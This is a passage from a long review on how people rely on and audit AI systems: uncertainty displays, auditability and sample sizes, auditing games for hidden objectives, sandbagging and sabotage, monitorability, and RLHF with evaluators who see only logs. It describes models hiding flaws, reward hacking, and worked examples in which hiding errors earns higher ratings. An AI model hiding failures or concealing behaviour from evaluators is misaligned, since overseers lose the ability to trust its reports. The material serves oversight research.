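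Scores for each step had a different effect. People who saw them agreed with the AI no more often than people who saw no scores, but they checked its answers less. They opened links on about 32% of questions, against 56%, and searched the web on 25%, against 34%. The sizes of these differences are doubtful, because the paper also reports how often people opened links after right and wrong answers, and both figures are 20% or less, too low to average 32%. A questionnaire at the end found no significant differences in trust between the groups, so the changes in agreement and checking would not have been clear from the questionnaire alone.

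More accurate uncertainty scores might have helped more. Villavicencio and colleagues chose not to select answers with accurate scores, because language models are often overconfident in practice. If nearly every answer has a high confidence score, even an ideal user can learn little from the scores about which answers are wrong.

People also disagree about what such scores mean. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people about chatbots that display their confidence. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the source. One thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer, so users didn't need to check it again. Several switched between interpretations during the interview.

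Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer each, about caring for a plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers came with a confidence label, a percentage or a list of sources. The format only slightly changed how much people said they would trust the chatbot. The largest differences were around 0.15 standard deviations, and they disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

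Before they learned this, people rated right answers only slightly more accurate than wrong ones (3.78 versus 3.63 out of 5), although the wrong answer about the drug recommended a starting dose five times too high. The study measured what people said after reading a single screenshot. Nobody had to act on an answer, so the results may not predict reliance.

A chatbot can also express uncertainty in words. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while a more impersonal wording worked less well. This helps only if models express uncertainty when they are more likely to be wrong. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites earlier findings that language models writing in English were less accurate when they expressed certainty.

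With such a model, the reasonable habit of following only high-confidence predictions can be worse than guessing. Suppose the lender's model in the earlier example gave high confidence for the self-employed applicants and low confidence for the salaried ones. An officer who followed only the high-confidence predictions would have a perfect reliance level of 50%, but would get only 20 of the 100 applicants right, 15 of them self-employed and 5 salaried.

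## Auditability: what a given auditor can establish

A loan officer who relies on a model decides one application at a time, while an auditor has to determine whether a claim about the whole model is true, such as a lender's claim that the model approves rural and urban applicants at similar rates. Whether the auditor can do this depends on the claim and the model, but also on how much the auditor is allowed to see, what they know, how long they have and who pays them.

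### Definitions with and without an auditor

Some definitions treat auditability as a feature of the system alone. *The Need for Standardized Explainability* (2020) links interpretability to how a model behaves and auditability to whether it behaves as expected, without specifying whose expectations count or who checks. *A Framework for Responsible AI Systems* (2025) calls auditability a system functionality that helps people trace decisions and hold someone responsible for them.

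*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) compares several other definitions of auditability. In 2019, the expert group behind the EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI described it as enabling the assessment of algorithms, data and design processes. A later definition adds that "interested third parties" must be able to probe, understand and review what an algorithm does. A related idea, "reviewability", emphasises records such as documentation and system logs. Verma and colleagues combine these ideas, defining auditability as the capacity of a system and the processes around it to be independently evaluated against set standards.

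*AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) starts from the auditor instead, defining auditability as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant evidence for answering concrete questions about a system. This is an improvement, but an auditor can obtain all the relevant evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion. None of these definitions limits how often the auditor may be wrong, so an auditor who answered by tossing a coin could claim to have settled any question.

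Taken together, the definitions support a relational one. A claim about a system is auditable for a particular auditor if that auditor has the access, skill, time and incentives to carry out a procedure for which

*P(auditor rejects the claim | the claim is true) ≤ α*

*P(auditor accepts the claim | the claim is false) ≤ β*

Here *α* and *β* are the error rates that whoever relies on the audit will accept. If the claim is about a quantity, "false" must mean false by some margin, because no realistic sample could distinguish a gap of 5 percentage points from one of 5.01. People can still call a system auditable without naming an auditor if they mean that realistic auditors can check the claims that matter most.

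This also separates auditability from transparency, interpretability and accountability. Transparency is the availability of information about a system, and interpretability concerns whether a given person can make sense of it. Accountability means that someone must answer for what the system does. *AI auditing* (2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of a specified target against stated expectations, and makes accountability the aim of any audit. But an audit can succeed without achieving that aim. For example, an auditor might prove that the lender's claim is false when no law obliges the lender to respond.

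### A public model that nobody studies and a secret one that anyone can query

Suppose one lender publishes every weight of a large neural network, but no auditor has time to run or study it. A second lender keeps its model secret but lets auditors submit as many test applications as they like. The published model is more transparent, and with enough time it would also be more auditable, since auditors could both run it and inspect its weights. Without that time, they can't establish anything about how the published model treats applicants, but they can estimate the secret model's approval rates as precisely as they want.

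Shen (2022) argues in *Trust in AI* that being able to run a black box at will is both necessary and sufficient for trusting it, and that interpretability is neither. If people have plenty of cases of the kind they care about, they can estimate the model's behaviour from a sample. Otherwise, they have to infer it from other evidence. Shen accepts that interpretability can reduce how much data people need, and that it helps when nobody has specified exactly what the model should do.

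Even unlimited queries can't show whether the lender obtained the secret model's training data lawfully, or whether the model answering the auditor is the one that scores real applicants. To check the second point, the auditor would need other evidence, such as a sample of real applications with the decisions the lender sent out. With queries alone, the secret model is therefore auditable for claims about its approval rates, but not for claims about its origins or its use.

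### What each kind of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. The last column applies them to a lender's model.

| Access | What the auditor gets | A claim it could help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs the auditor chooses | Approval rates for two groups are similar |
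| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output | Few refused applicants were close to approval |
| White-box | Weights, internal activity and gradients, and the ability to train the model further | Postcode does not enter the score |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data and the developer's own test results | The lender corrected known errors in its records before training |

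Outside-the-box access complements white-box access but doesn't include it. An auditor who has only the documents can't run any tests, and one who has only the weights may not know what data produced them.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can show that a failure exists but can't rule one out, because no finite number of queries covers every input. An auditor with white-box access can use gradients to search directly for inputs that make the model fail. A black-box auditor might need many queries just to estimate those gradients. Fine-tuning a language model on a few examples can also reveal harmful abilities that its developer had suppressed but not removed. A developer who knows which tests are coming can fix the outputs on those tests without fixing the underlying problem.

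In one of their examples, an auditor wants to know whether a language model flatters users by adapting its answers when they reveal that they are conservative or liberal. With black-box access, the auditor can only try examples and look for signs of pandering. With white-box access, they can train a classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which kind of user it is talking to. If the classifier can't do this, the model probably isn't using the information. This evidence depends on the quality of the classifier, however, since a better one might succeed.

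*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Black-box tests work on any kind of model, show what the system would do and carry less risk of leaking trade secrets. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, since the minimum access may not be enough. Casper and colleagues disagree more sharply with Shen, but mostly because they are addressing different claims. Queries are enough to support a claim about average behaviour on familiar kinds of applicant, but they are much weaker evidence that a model will never do something, or that it treats people fairly for the right reasons.

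Developers often object that white-box audits could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis they want on the developer's servers without copying the weights, or work in a secure room at the developer's offices. International nuclear inspectors already work on site, and financial auditors handle confidential records under contracts and professional rules.

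### How many files a fairness audit needs

An auditor's time limits how many cases they can test. Suppose the lender claims that it approves rural and urban applicants at the same rate, and the auditor compares random samples of equal size from the two groups. If the true rates are *p₁* and *p₂*, a standard approximation for the number of files needed from each group is

*n = (z_α + z_β)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

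The two *z* values come from the normal distribution and depend on the allowed error rates. For a 5% chance of a false alarm, counting gaps in either direction, *z_α* is 1.96. The value of *z_β* is 0.84 for a 20% chance of missing a real gap and 1.64 for a 5% chance.

| True approval rates | Files per group, missing 20% of such gaps | Files per group, missing 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 50% | 385 | 640 |
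| 60% and 55% | 1,530 | 2,530 |
| 60% and 59% | 37,800 | 62,600 |

A gap one-tenth the size requires roughly a hundred times as many files. If the lender receives 400 rural applications a year, an auditor working from one year's records could detect a gap of 10 percentage points. For a gap of 5 points, they would need almost four years of records, and the lender would probably have replaced the model by then. Query access solves this problem because the auditor can submit thousands of invented applications, but if these don't resemble real ones, the result won't describe the lender's real applicants.

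A different calculation is needed if the lender says that an applicant's postcode never changes the decision. The auditor can submit the same application twice with different postcodes, and one pair with different results disproves the claim. If postcode affects a share *q* of applications, the chance that *n* random pairs all miss the effect is *(1 − q)ⁿ*. When *q* is one in a thousand, about 3,000 pairs bring this chance down to 5%, so finding no difference in that many pairs is good evidence that these changes affect fewer than one applicant in a thousand. That could still be nearly 200 people for a lender with 200,000 applicants.

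If the model is a scorecard, an auditor with white-box access could tell in a minute whether it uses postcode by reading the list of features. They would still need data to check whether other features, such as housing type, act as proxies for postcode.

### What different auditors know

Technical skill affects which questions an auditor can answer, but the lender or its software can supply some of it. Waltersdorfer and colleagues describe a federal agency that used machine learning to extract information from environmental permits. The system's operators, who were not machine learning experts, wanted to know how confident the system was about each type of information over time. Legal analysts wanted to know whether a particular run had worked. The plan was to give both groups ready-made queries for searching the system's records without writing code, though such queries cover only the problems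 somebody expected.

Ordinary users can also know things that experts don't. An applicant refused a loan knows whether they missed a payment that the lender recorded as missed, while an expert auditor would see an entry that looks like any other. However, the applicant sees only one decision, so they can establish that their own record is wrong but not how common such errors are.

If many applicants pooled their records, they could begin to estimate this, but the people who joined would probably not be typical. Suppose 5% of 10,000 applicants have an error in their records, and 40% of them join, compared with 10% of everyone else. Then 200 of the 1,150 participants, or about 17%, will have an error. The group would discover a real problem but greatly overestimate how common it is. An expert with access to a random sample could correct the estimate, but might never have thought to look for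 the error.

*PROBE* (2026) describes such an auditor mathematically. It trains a language model to audit AI agents by talking to them as a customer would. At turn *k*, the auditor chooses its message *uₖ* with probability

*π(uₖ | Hₖ₋₁, x)*

where *x* is the scenario and *Hₖ₋₁* is the conversation so far. This is a user model of an auditor. The conversation and the scenario are its access, the maximum number of turns is its time and the reward it receives in training is its incentive. Its skill is whatever it has learned about choosing messages.

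Separate verifiers see the full record, including actions the agent took out of the customer's sight, and decide whether the agent broke the rules. An ordinary customer could cause any violation found this way but might never notice it, because the evidence could be in the part of the record that only the verifiers see. Together, the auditor and the verifiers can establish violations that the auditor could not establish alone.

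### Who the auditor works for

An auditor's incentives also affect the error rates. Suppose an auditor's tests miss 20% of unfair models, and the auditor hides 40% of the failures they find to avoid losing a client. They will report only 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of unfair models and pass the other 52%. Better access or more files would not help much, because the auditor would still hide 40% of the failures they found.

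Verma and colleagues compare internal and external auditors. Internal auditors can check code and training data before release, but outsiders tend not to find them credible, and companies rarely publish their findings. External auditors are more independent but depend on the company for information. *AI auditing* defines an auditor as operationally separate from the team that built the system, which excludes some internal checks. Casper and colleagues point to American financial auditing, where the law restricts conflicts of interest and a public board sets standards for auditors.

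An internal auditor may therefore be able to establish that a claim is true but not to convince anyone else. If a regulator has to rely on the result, the relevant error rates are those the regulator has reason to expect from that auditor, allowing for the chance that the auditor is dishonest.

### Looking for a hidden objective

Finding an unknown problem is harder than testing a stated claim. Researchers study this with *auditing games*, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another group tries to find it. In the best-known game (Marks and colleagues, 2025), four teams with different access investigated a language model with a hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

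Four teams are too few to tell how much of the difference came from access and how much from skill. People also can't play the same game twice, because they would already know the answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports a similar problem with a game about models that deliberately do badly on tests. The game had ten models but only one team of auditors, which is too few to estimate how often such an audit would succeed.

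An AI agent described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* solved Marks and colleagues' game in 13% of attempts. It tended to settle on an early guess and stop looking for alternatives. Running many copies and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%, so an auditor's chances depend partly on how much computing time they have.

AuditBench, from Sheshadri and colleagues, extends this to 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was trained not to confess to it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could question a model and use one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (pieces of words), it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

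| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with prompts from a second AI | 58.0% |

White-box tools helped the investigator with some models, but overall it did better with the best black-box tools, which need no access to the model's internals. White-box access allows more kinds of test, as Casper and colleagues argue, but this investigator could not make full use of them.

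Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. The investigator often ignored useful tools. In two-thirds of the attempts where it could have a model continue raw text but had to write the prompts itself, it never used the tool. Some tools also distracted it. For example, steering models towards honesty produced false confessions. In other cases the investigator had the right evidence but didn't draw the right conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. A white-box tool showed internal activity related to the input and output format of such problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding.

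Success also depended on how the models were trained. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded 51% of the time with models that had learned their behaviours from documents describing them, and 22% of the time with models that had learned from example conversations, using a training method that explicitly penalised confessions. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a related pattern in models with planted biases. The more readily a model stated its bias, the more often a black-box auditor found it, with a correlation of 0.79. High success rates on models that readily state their flaws may therefore be weak evidence of how well audits work on models that hide them better.

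AuditBench also measures only one of the two error rates, the rate of missed behaviours. Every model in it has a hidden behaviour, so the investigator can't raise a false alarm about a model without one, and it isn't penalised for making nine wrong guesses alongside a correct one. A real auditor who gave a developer ten guesses would have to find out which one was correct.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent correctly identified three models that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and cleared two harmless ones. Someone guessing at random would get all five right one time in 32, so the result is unlikely to be luck. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, so the test gives little evidence about whether an auditor could catch models that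 had been.

### An audit for toxic training data

An auditor can also have enough information and fail to use it. Guo and colleagues tested this with two small language models, one trained on toxic internet comments and the other on harmless ones. An auditor saw some text and one model's continuation, and had to decide whether that model was the toxic one. The explanation listed between one and five *features* of the model's internal activity, each with a short description. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's activity down into many simpler patterns.

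For an ideal user, the value of the explanation rose up to three features and then levelled off, since three features provided nearly all the useful information even without the text. The actual auditor was another language model, Qwen3-14B. One or two features did not measurably improve its accuracy, and three, four and five features improved it by only 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. Qwen3-14B failed to use most of the available information, although it gained slightly from the fourth and fifth features, which would have given an ideal user almost nothing new.

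The comparison is somewhat unfair to the auditor because the ideal user knows how often each feature occurs with each model, while Qwen had no labelled examples. The researchers also asked Qwen whether the model was "toxic/harmful", which is not quite the same as asking about its training data. Only the prompt with features included an instruction to act as a security analyst, so some of the small gain may come from the wording. No people took part, so the experiment can't show how much a human auditor would gain.

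Small gains in accuracy can still matter to an auditor who examines many texts. Suppose they judge each text correctly 60% of the time. The majority of their verdicts on 101 texts from the same model would then be right about 98% of the time. If an explanation raised their accuracy on each text to 64%, they would need only about half as many texts for the same result. This works only if their errors are independent, which they are not when the auditor misreads the same feature in every text.

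### Legal duties that depend on people's understanding

Some claims that auditors have to check are about users. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations deploying them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Under Article 14, such a system must enable the people who oversee it to understand what it can and cannot do, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, and overrule or stop it. The Act counts most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so these duties cover the lender's model.

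Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay.

An auditor who examines only the model can't establish that loan officers can interpret its scores. They would have to test loan officers or use a user model already checked against loan officers, and the result would depend on which officers they chose. The Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. If officers misread the scores, the provider and the lender could dispute whether the provider's design or the lender's training was at fault. Verma and colleagues note that the Act treats explainability as essential but gives no specific techniques or rules for achieving it. An auditor therefore has to decide how much misunderstanding to accept.

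### Reasoning that has become less dependable as evidence

Auditors of language models often read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes audits before a model's release from monitoring the model in use and investigating incidents. All three can draw on visible reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Like auditability, monitorability depends on who is watching and what they can see.

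In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Newer models' visible reasoning has become a less dependable guide to what they are doing, partly because they can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down. The underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, adds that some of these changes have come faster than the institute expected.

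A developer could therefore give an auditor the same access, time and tools for a new model as for the old one, and the auditor would be able to establish less about the new model. To keep the same error rates, the auditor would need more time or other kinds of evidence.

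## Evaluators with mistaken beliefs

Auditors check systems that already exist, but people's judgements also shape systems during training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train chatbots. Evaluators compare pairs of outputs, a *reward model* learns to predict which they prefer, and the developer trains the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If evaluators are wrong about what the system did, training can reward it for misleading them.

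*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the developers had known that these evaluators believed the hand was holding the ball, they could have treated the approval as approval of grasping. A user model of the evaluator would supply this information.

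### Rating what seems to have happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a formal version of the problem. Let *s* be everything that happened while the system worked, and *G(s)* its true value to the evaluator. The evaluator sees only an observation *o*, such as a log file, and has a belief *b(s | o)* about what happened. Their rating is the expected value under that belief:

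*r(o) = Σₛ b(s | o) · G(s)*

When they compare two observations, they prefer *o* to *o′* with probability

*1 / (1 + exp(−k[r(o) − r(o′)]))*

where a larger *k* means that they pick the higher-rated one more reliably. Lang and colleagues call this an optimistic assumption, since real people are less consistent. Standard RLHF also assumes that evaluators see everything, so it treats *r(o)* as the value of whatever really happened.

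Suppose an assistant installs software and the evaluator sees only the log. When the log is clean, the evaluator assigns probability 0.9 to success and 0.1 to a hidden failure.

| Outcome | True value | Log | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 | Clean | 0.9 |
| Visible failure | 0 | Error | 0 |
| Hidden failure | 0 | Clean | 0.9 |

A hidden failure earns as much as a success. If installations succeed 60% of the time, the assistant could behave in several ways:

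| Behaviour | True average value | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Try, and show any error | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Try, and hide any error | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Always fail, and hide it | 0 | 0.90 |
| Try, show any error, and prove each success with a long report | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Training on these ratings does not favour working software over a failure that the assistant hides. The last row assumes that reading the report lowers the evaluator's utility by 0.05 but removes all doubt. If the assistant cannot hide errors, training favours these reports even though the evaluator would be better off without them.

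The ratings are wrong because the evaluator's belief stays at 0.9 however the assistant behaves, so their trust in clean logs is unwarranted. Lang and colleagues show that an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how the system behaves does not have this problem. If the evaluator knew that the assistant hid every error, they would give success a probability of 0.6 after seeing a clean log, and hiding errors would no longer raise the average rating.

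### Inflated appearances and wasted effort

Lang and colleagues define two ways in which training can go wrong, comparing the trained system's behaviour with the best possible behaviour:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that evaluators overestimate the trained system by more on average, and that it gets a higher average rating.
- *Overjustification* means that evaluators underestimate the trained system by less on average, but that its true average value is lower.

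Hiding errors is an example of deceptive inflation, and the unwanted reports are an example of overjustification. Neither definition requires the system to intend anything. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student spending a whole weekly meeting on the details of last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

They prove that at least one of these problems must occur if no behaviour has both the highest ratings and the highest true value. The proof also assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. A system's average rating minus its true average value equals its average overestimate minus its average underestimate. This difference is larger for the highest-rated behaviour than for the best behaviour, because the highest-rated behaviour has a higher rating and a lower true value. Its average overestimate must therefore be larger, or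 its average underestimate smaller.

Making evaluators more suspicious does not necessarily help. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant has installed drivers for a graphics card and can try to install CUDA, a package that uses them. Success scores 10, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6. If the log does not mention CUDA, the assistant either never tried, which scores 0, or hid a failure. An evaluator who suspects a hidden failure with probability *p* rates such a log at −6*p*, compared with −5 for a visible error. The assistant therefore gets a better rating by hiding errors as long as *p* is below 5/6, or about 83%.

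Now suppose the installation has a 10% chance of success and the evaluator's suspicion is 90%. The assistant should not try, because trying is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5 on average. But this evaluator rates silence at −5.4, so training leads the assistant to attempt an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding a failure.

### Real evaluators before and after training

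Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on approval makes a model's mistakes harder for people to detect. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and one on general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written simple tests.

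The researchers then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer and 10 students ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators didn't know whether the model had produced an output before or after the training.

| Task | Wrong judgements before | After | Wrong outputs accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
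| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved more outputs after the training, although the models were hardly more accurate. Some faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote, much like failures that leave no trace in a log. The programs were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on their tests.

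The paper presented these results as an unintended effect of ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code and dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward models for the questions were not given the passages, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded convincing. The code also cut the passages given to the language model being trained so short that, according to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The language model could therefore learn to sound convincing but not to answer correctly.

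Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full passages. They also used a newer language model and had it reason in writing before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, where chance is 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text seems to have mattered a great deal.

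Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the corrected model would still mislead people. They also did not repeat the training with corrected code on the programming task, where the original code had truncated roughly a third of the prompts. Wen and colleagues told them that they had limited the information deliberately, to imitate evaluators who lack the time to check everything. A reward model without access to the passage is an evaluator with partial observations, so the original result illustrates the kind of failure that Lang and colleagues describe. But it is weak evidence about how often this happens when developers give both models the text they need. Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk, and note that training on feedback from a product's users has produced misleading behaviour in practice.

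### Recovering the true values

If developers know what evaluators believe, they can try to work backwards from the ratings to the true values. In the example with the logs, let *S*, *F* and *H* be the unknown values of a success, a visible failure and a hidden failure. The error log gives *F* = 0, and the clean log gives

*0.9S + 0.1H = 0.9*

This is one equation with two unknowns. The true values, *S* = 1 and *H* = 0, satisfy it, but so do *S* = 0 and *H* = 9, and a system trained on the second pair would try to produce hidden failures. More ratings of clean logs would not help, because they would all give the same equation.

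The developers could settle this by assuming that all failures are worth the same. Then *H* = *F* = 0, so *S* = 1. But if a hidden failure is actually worth −1, the evaluator will rate clean logs at 0.8, and the developers will infer that a success is worth about 0.89 and a hidden failure 0. They will still prefer success, but will underestimate the harm of hiding a failure.

Another solution is to show evaluators something that gives them a different belief. Suppose a screenshot leaves the evaluator thinking that success and hidden failure are equally likely, and they rate it 0.5. This gives *0.5S + 0.5H = 0.5*, and the two equations have only one solution, *S* = 1 and *H* = 0. We can work out both values from the ratings even though the evaluator never finds out what happened in either case.

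Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined the *ambiguity*. It consists of every change *G′* to the values that leaves all the ratings the same, so that

*Σₛ b(s | o) · G′(s) = 0* for every *o*

and that is consistent with what the developers already know about the values. In the example with only the logs, one such change is to raise *S* by 1 and lower *H* by 9, since 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. If the only such change is zero, comparisons determine the true values up to a constant added to all of them, which doesn't affect which behaviour is best.

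They tested this on the CUDA task and on a similar one, in which an assistant has installed Python and can add NumPy, a mathematics package. By default, the NumPy installer reports only errors, so no output means either that the installation succeeded or that the assistant never attempted it. The researchers simulated the evaluator and knew its beliefs exactly.

| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief about silence | Standard RLHF | RLHF with the belief model |
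|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Tries anyway | Doesn't try (best) |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% success | Doesn't try | Installs normally (best) |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% success | Installs with a long log | Installs normally (best) |

The two NumPy rows differ only in what the evaluator believes. Standard RLHF taught the assistant to skip the work when the evaluator was trusting and to produce unwanted detail when the evaluator was sceptical. The belief model corrected both mistakes because the NumPy task has no ambiguity. The evaluator cannot distinguish success from no attempt. But the value of a run is the sum of the values of its steps, and the runs that the evaluator can identify provide enough information about those steps.

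The CUDA task does have ambiguity, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had turned off error messages. The ratings therefore determine only an average value for the two kinds of success, and the learned values can favour turning off error messages. Lang and colleagues attribute the good result in the second row to luck. They also show that if ambiguity remains, using a correct belief model can lead to worse behaviour than standard RLHF, giving a case in which this happens for some of the values consistent with the ratings.

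### When the belief model is slightly wrong

Developers will never know people's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in the belief model causes only a limited error in the inferred values. The limit is proportional to the error in the belief model and also depends on how much the evaluator's beliefs differ between observations.

For example, suppose the developers think a clean log makes the evaluator 80% sure of success, when it actually makes the evaluator 90% sure. They are right about how sure the screenshot makes the evaluator.

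| Belief in success after the screenshot | Inferred value of success | Inferred value of hidden failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.17 | −0.17 |
| 85% | 0.70 | 1.70 |

The mistake does little harm when the screenshot leaves the evaluator 50% sure. At 85%, the screenshot provides almost the same information as the log, and the same mistake makes a hidden failure seem better than a success. So developers need both an accurate belief model and observations that lead to clearly different beliefs.

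The theorem also assumes unlimited comparisons. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) gives guarantees for a limited number of comparisons, in a setting where a program infers beliefs about hidden events from an imperfect model of the environment. The paper traces how errors in that model affect the beliefs and then the learned values, with experiments on synthetic data.

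Without further assumptions, developers cannot learn both an evaluator's beliefs and their values from ratings alone. An evaluator who rates a clean log at 0.9 may be 90% sure of a success worth 1, or completely sure of a success worth 0.9. Also asking evaluators what they think happened would help separate their beliefs from their values. Developers could also pay for full observations of some cases, much as auditors can ask for more access.

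### Beliefs about features

Nobody reading a log of thousands of lines assigns a probability to every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré therefore describe evaluators as thinking in terms of *features*, such as whether a program is simple or has a security flaw. Each feature *j* has an actual strength *aⱼ(s)*, a strength *bⱼ(o)* that the evaluator believes it has, and a weight *wⱼ* for how much they like it:

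*G(s) = Σⱼ aⱼ(s) · wⱼ*  and  *r(o) = Σⱼ bⱼ(o) · wⱼ*

This also covers evaluators who see everything but misunderstand it. Suppose a program is valid but has a security flaw, and the evaluator misses the flaw and rates the program 1. If they never notice a flaw in any program, their ratings contain no information about how much they mind flaws, and the weight inferred for a flaw could even be positive. But if they notice a flaw in another valid program and rate that program −2, the weight of a flaw must be −3. The developers can then correct the mistaken rating from 1 to −2.

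The true values can be recovered if the feature strengths of everything that could happen are weighted sums of the strengths that evaluators believe they see. Evaluators may be wrong about particular cases, provided that the belief model includes their mistakes. Knowledge about the weights that evaluators give to features can make up for missing observations, just as the assumption about failures did. In one of the paper's examples, assuming that a child likes scary stories exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons makes it possible to infer their taste in stories from ratings that would otherwise be too few.

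Correcting the rating requires something that can find the flaw the evaluator missed. Lang and Forré propose using a capable language model, whose internal activity would take the place of a list of features:

1. One version of the model reads only what the evaluator saw. Developers fit weights that predict the evaluator's ratings from its internal activity.
2. Another version reads the full record of what happened. Developers apply the same weights to its internal activity to estimate the true value.

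Listing the evaluator's features is unnecessary as long as a linear formula can translate a language model's internal activity into the evaluator's concepts and beliefs. The language model then *covers* the evaluator's belief model, meaning it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the evaluator's model can. It may also allow combinations that the evaluator's model rules out, so the ambiguity can be larger.

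The hardest part is giving the version in step 1 the evaluator's blind spots. If the evaluator lacks information, withholding it from the language model may be enough. If the evaluator has the information but misunderstands it, Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical evaluator or using a less capable version from earlier in its training. They warn that a prompt may change what the model writes without changing its internal activity, which may still reflect a flaw that the evaluator would miss.

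Lang and Forré did not test the proposal. Even if it works, it will need examples in which evaluators notice each kind of problem at least some of the time. If evaluators never notice a certain kind of flaw, even a perfect model of their beliefs cannot show how much they would mind it, unless the developers already know how that flaw compares with something the evaluators do notice.

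## Training a system against a model of its user

Ordinary training adjusts a model *f* until its outputs match the right answers. A developer can instead adjust it until the people who use it make good decisions. If *ℓ(y, a)* is the cost of taking action *a* when the truth is *y*, the aim is to choose the *f* that minimises the average of

*ℓ(y, h(x, f(x)))*

where *h* is the user, as before. Training usually works by calculating how a small change to *f* would change the cost, but nobody has a formula for *h*. Methods differ mainly in what they use instead: measured response times, recorded decisions, a neural network that imitates people, or a weaker language model that reads in their place.

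### Searching for the model that people follow fastest

Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, look for the model *M* that maximises

*p(X | M) · p(M)*

The first factor measures how well the model fits the data *X*. The second is a *prior*, a weight that favours some models before anyone looks at the data. Developers often base it on a rule of thumb such as *sparsity*, which favours models with few features. Lage and colleagues measured the prior by testing people. They scored each model as the longest response time they allowed minus the average time people took to predict the model's output.

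Scoring even one model requires a user study, so the method tries to test as few as possible:

1. Train several hundred models and keep those above an accuracy threshold. These all count as fitting the data equally well, so only the prior separates them.
2. Time people as they predict the outputs of one model.
3. Estimate the response time for every untested model from the results for models that rely on similar features. Each estimate has a mean *μ* and an uncertainty *σ*.
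4. Test the model with the lowest *μ − σ* next, and repeat.

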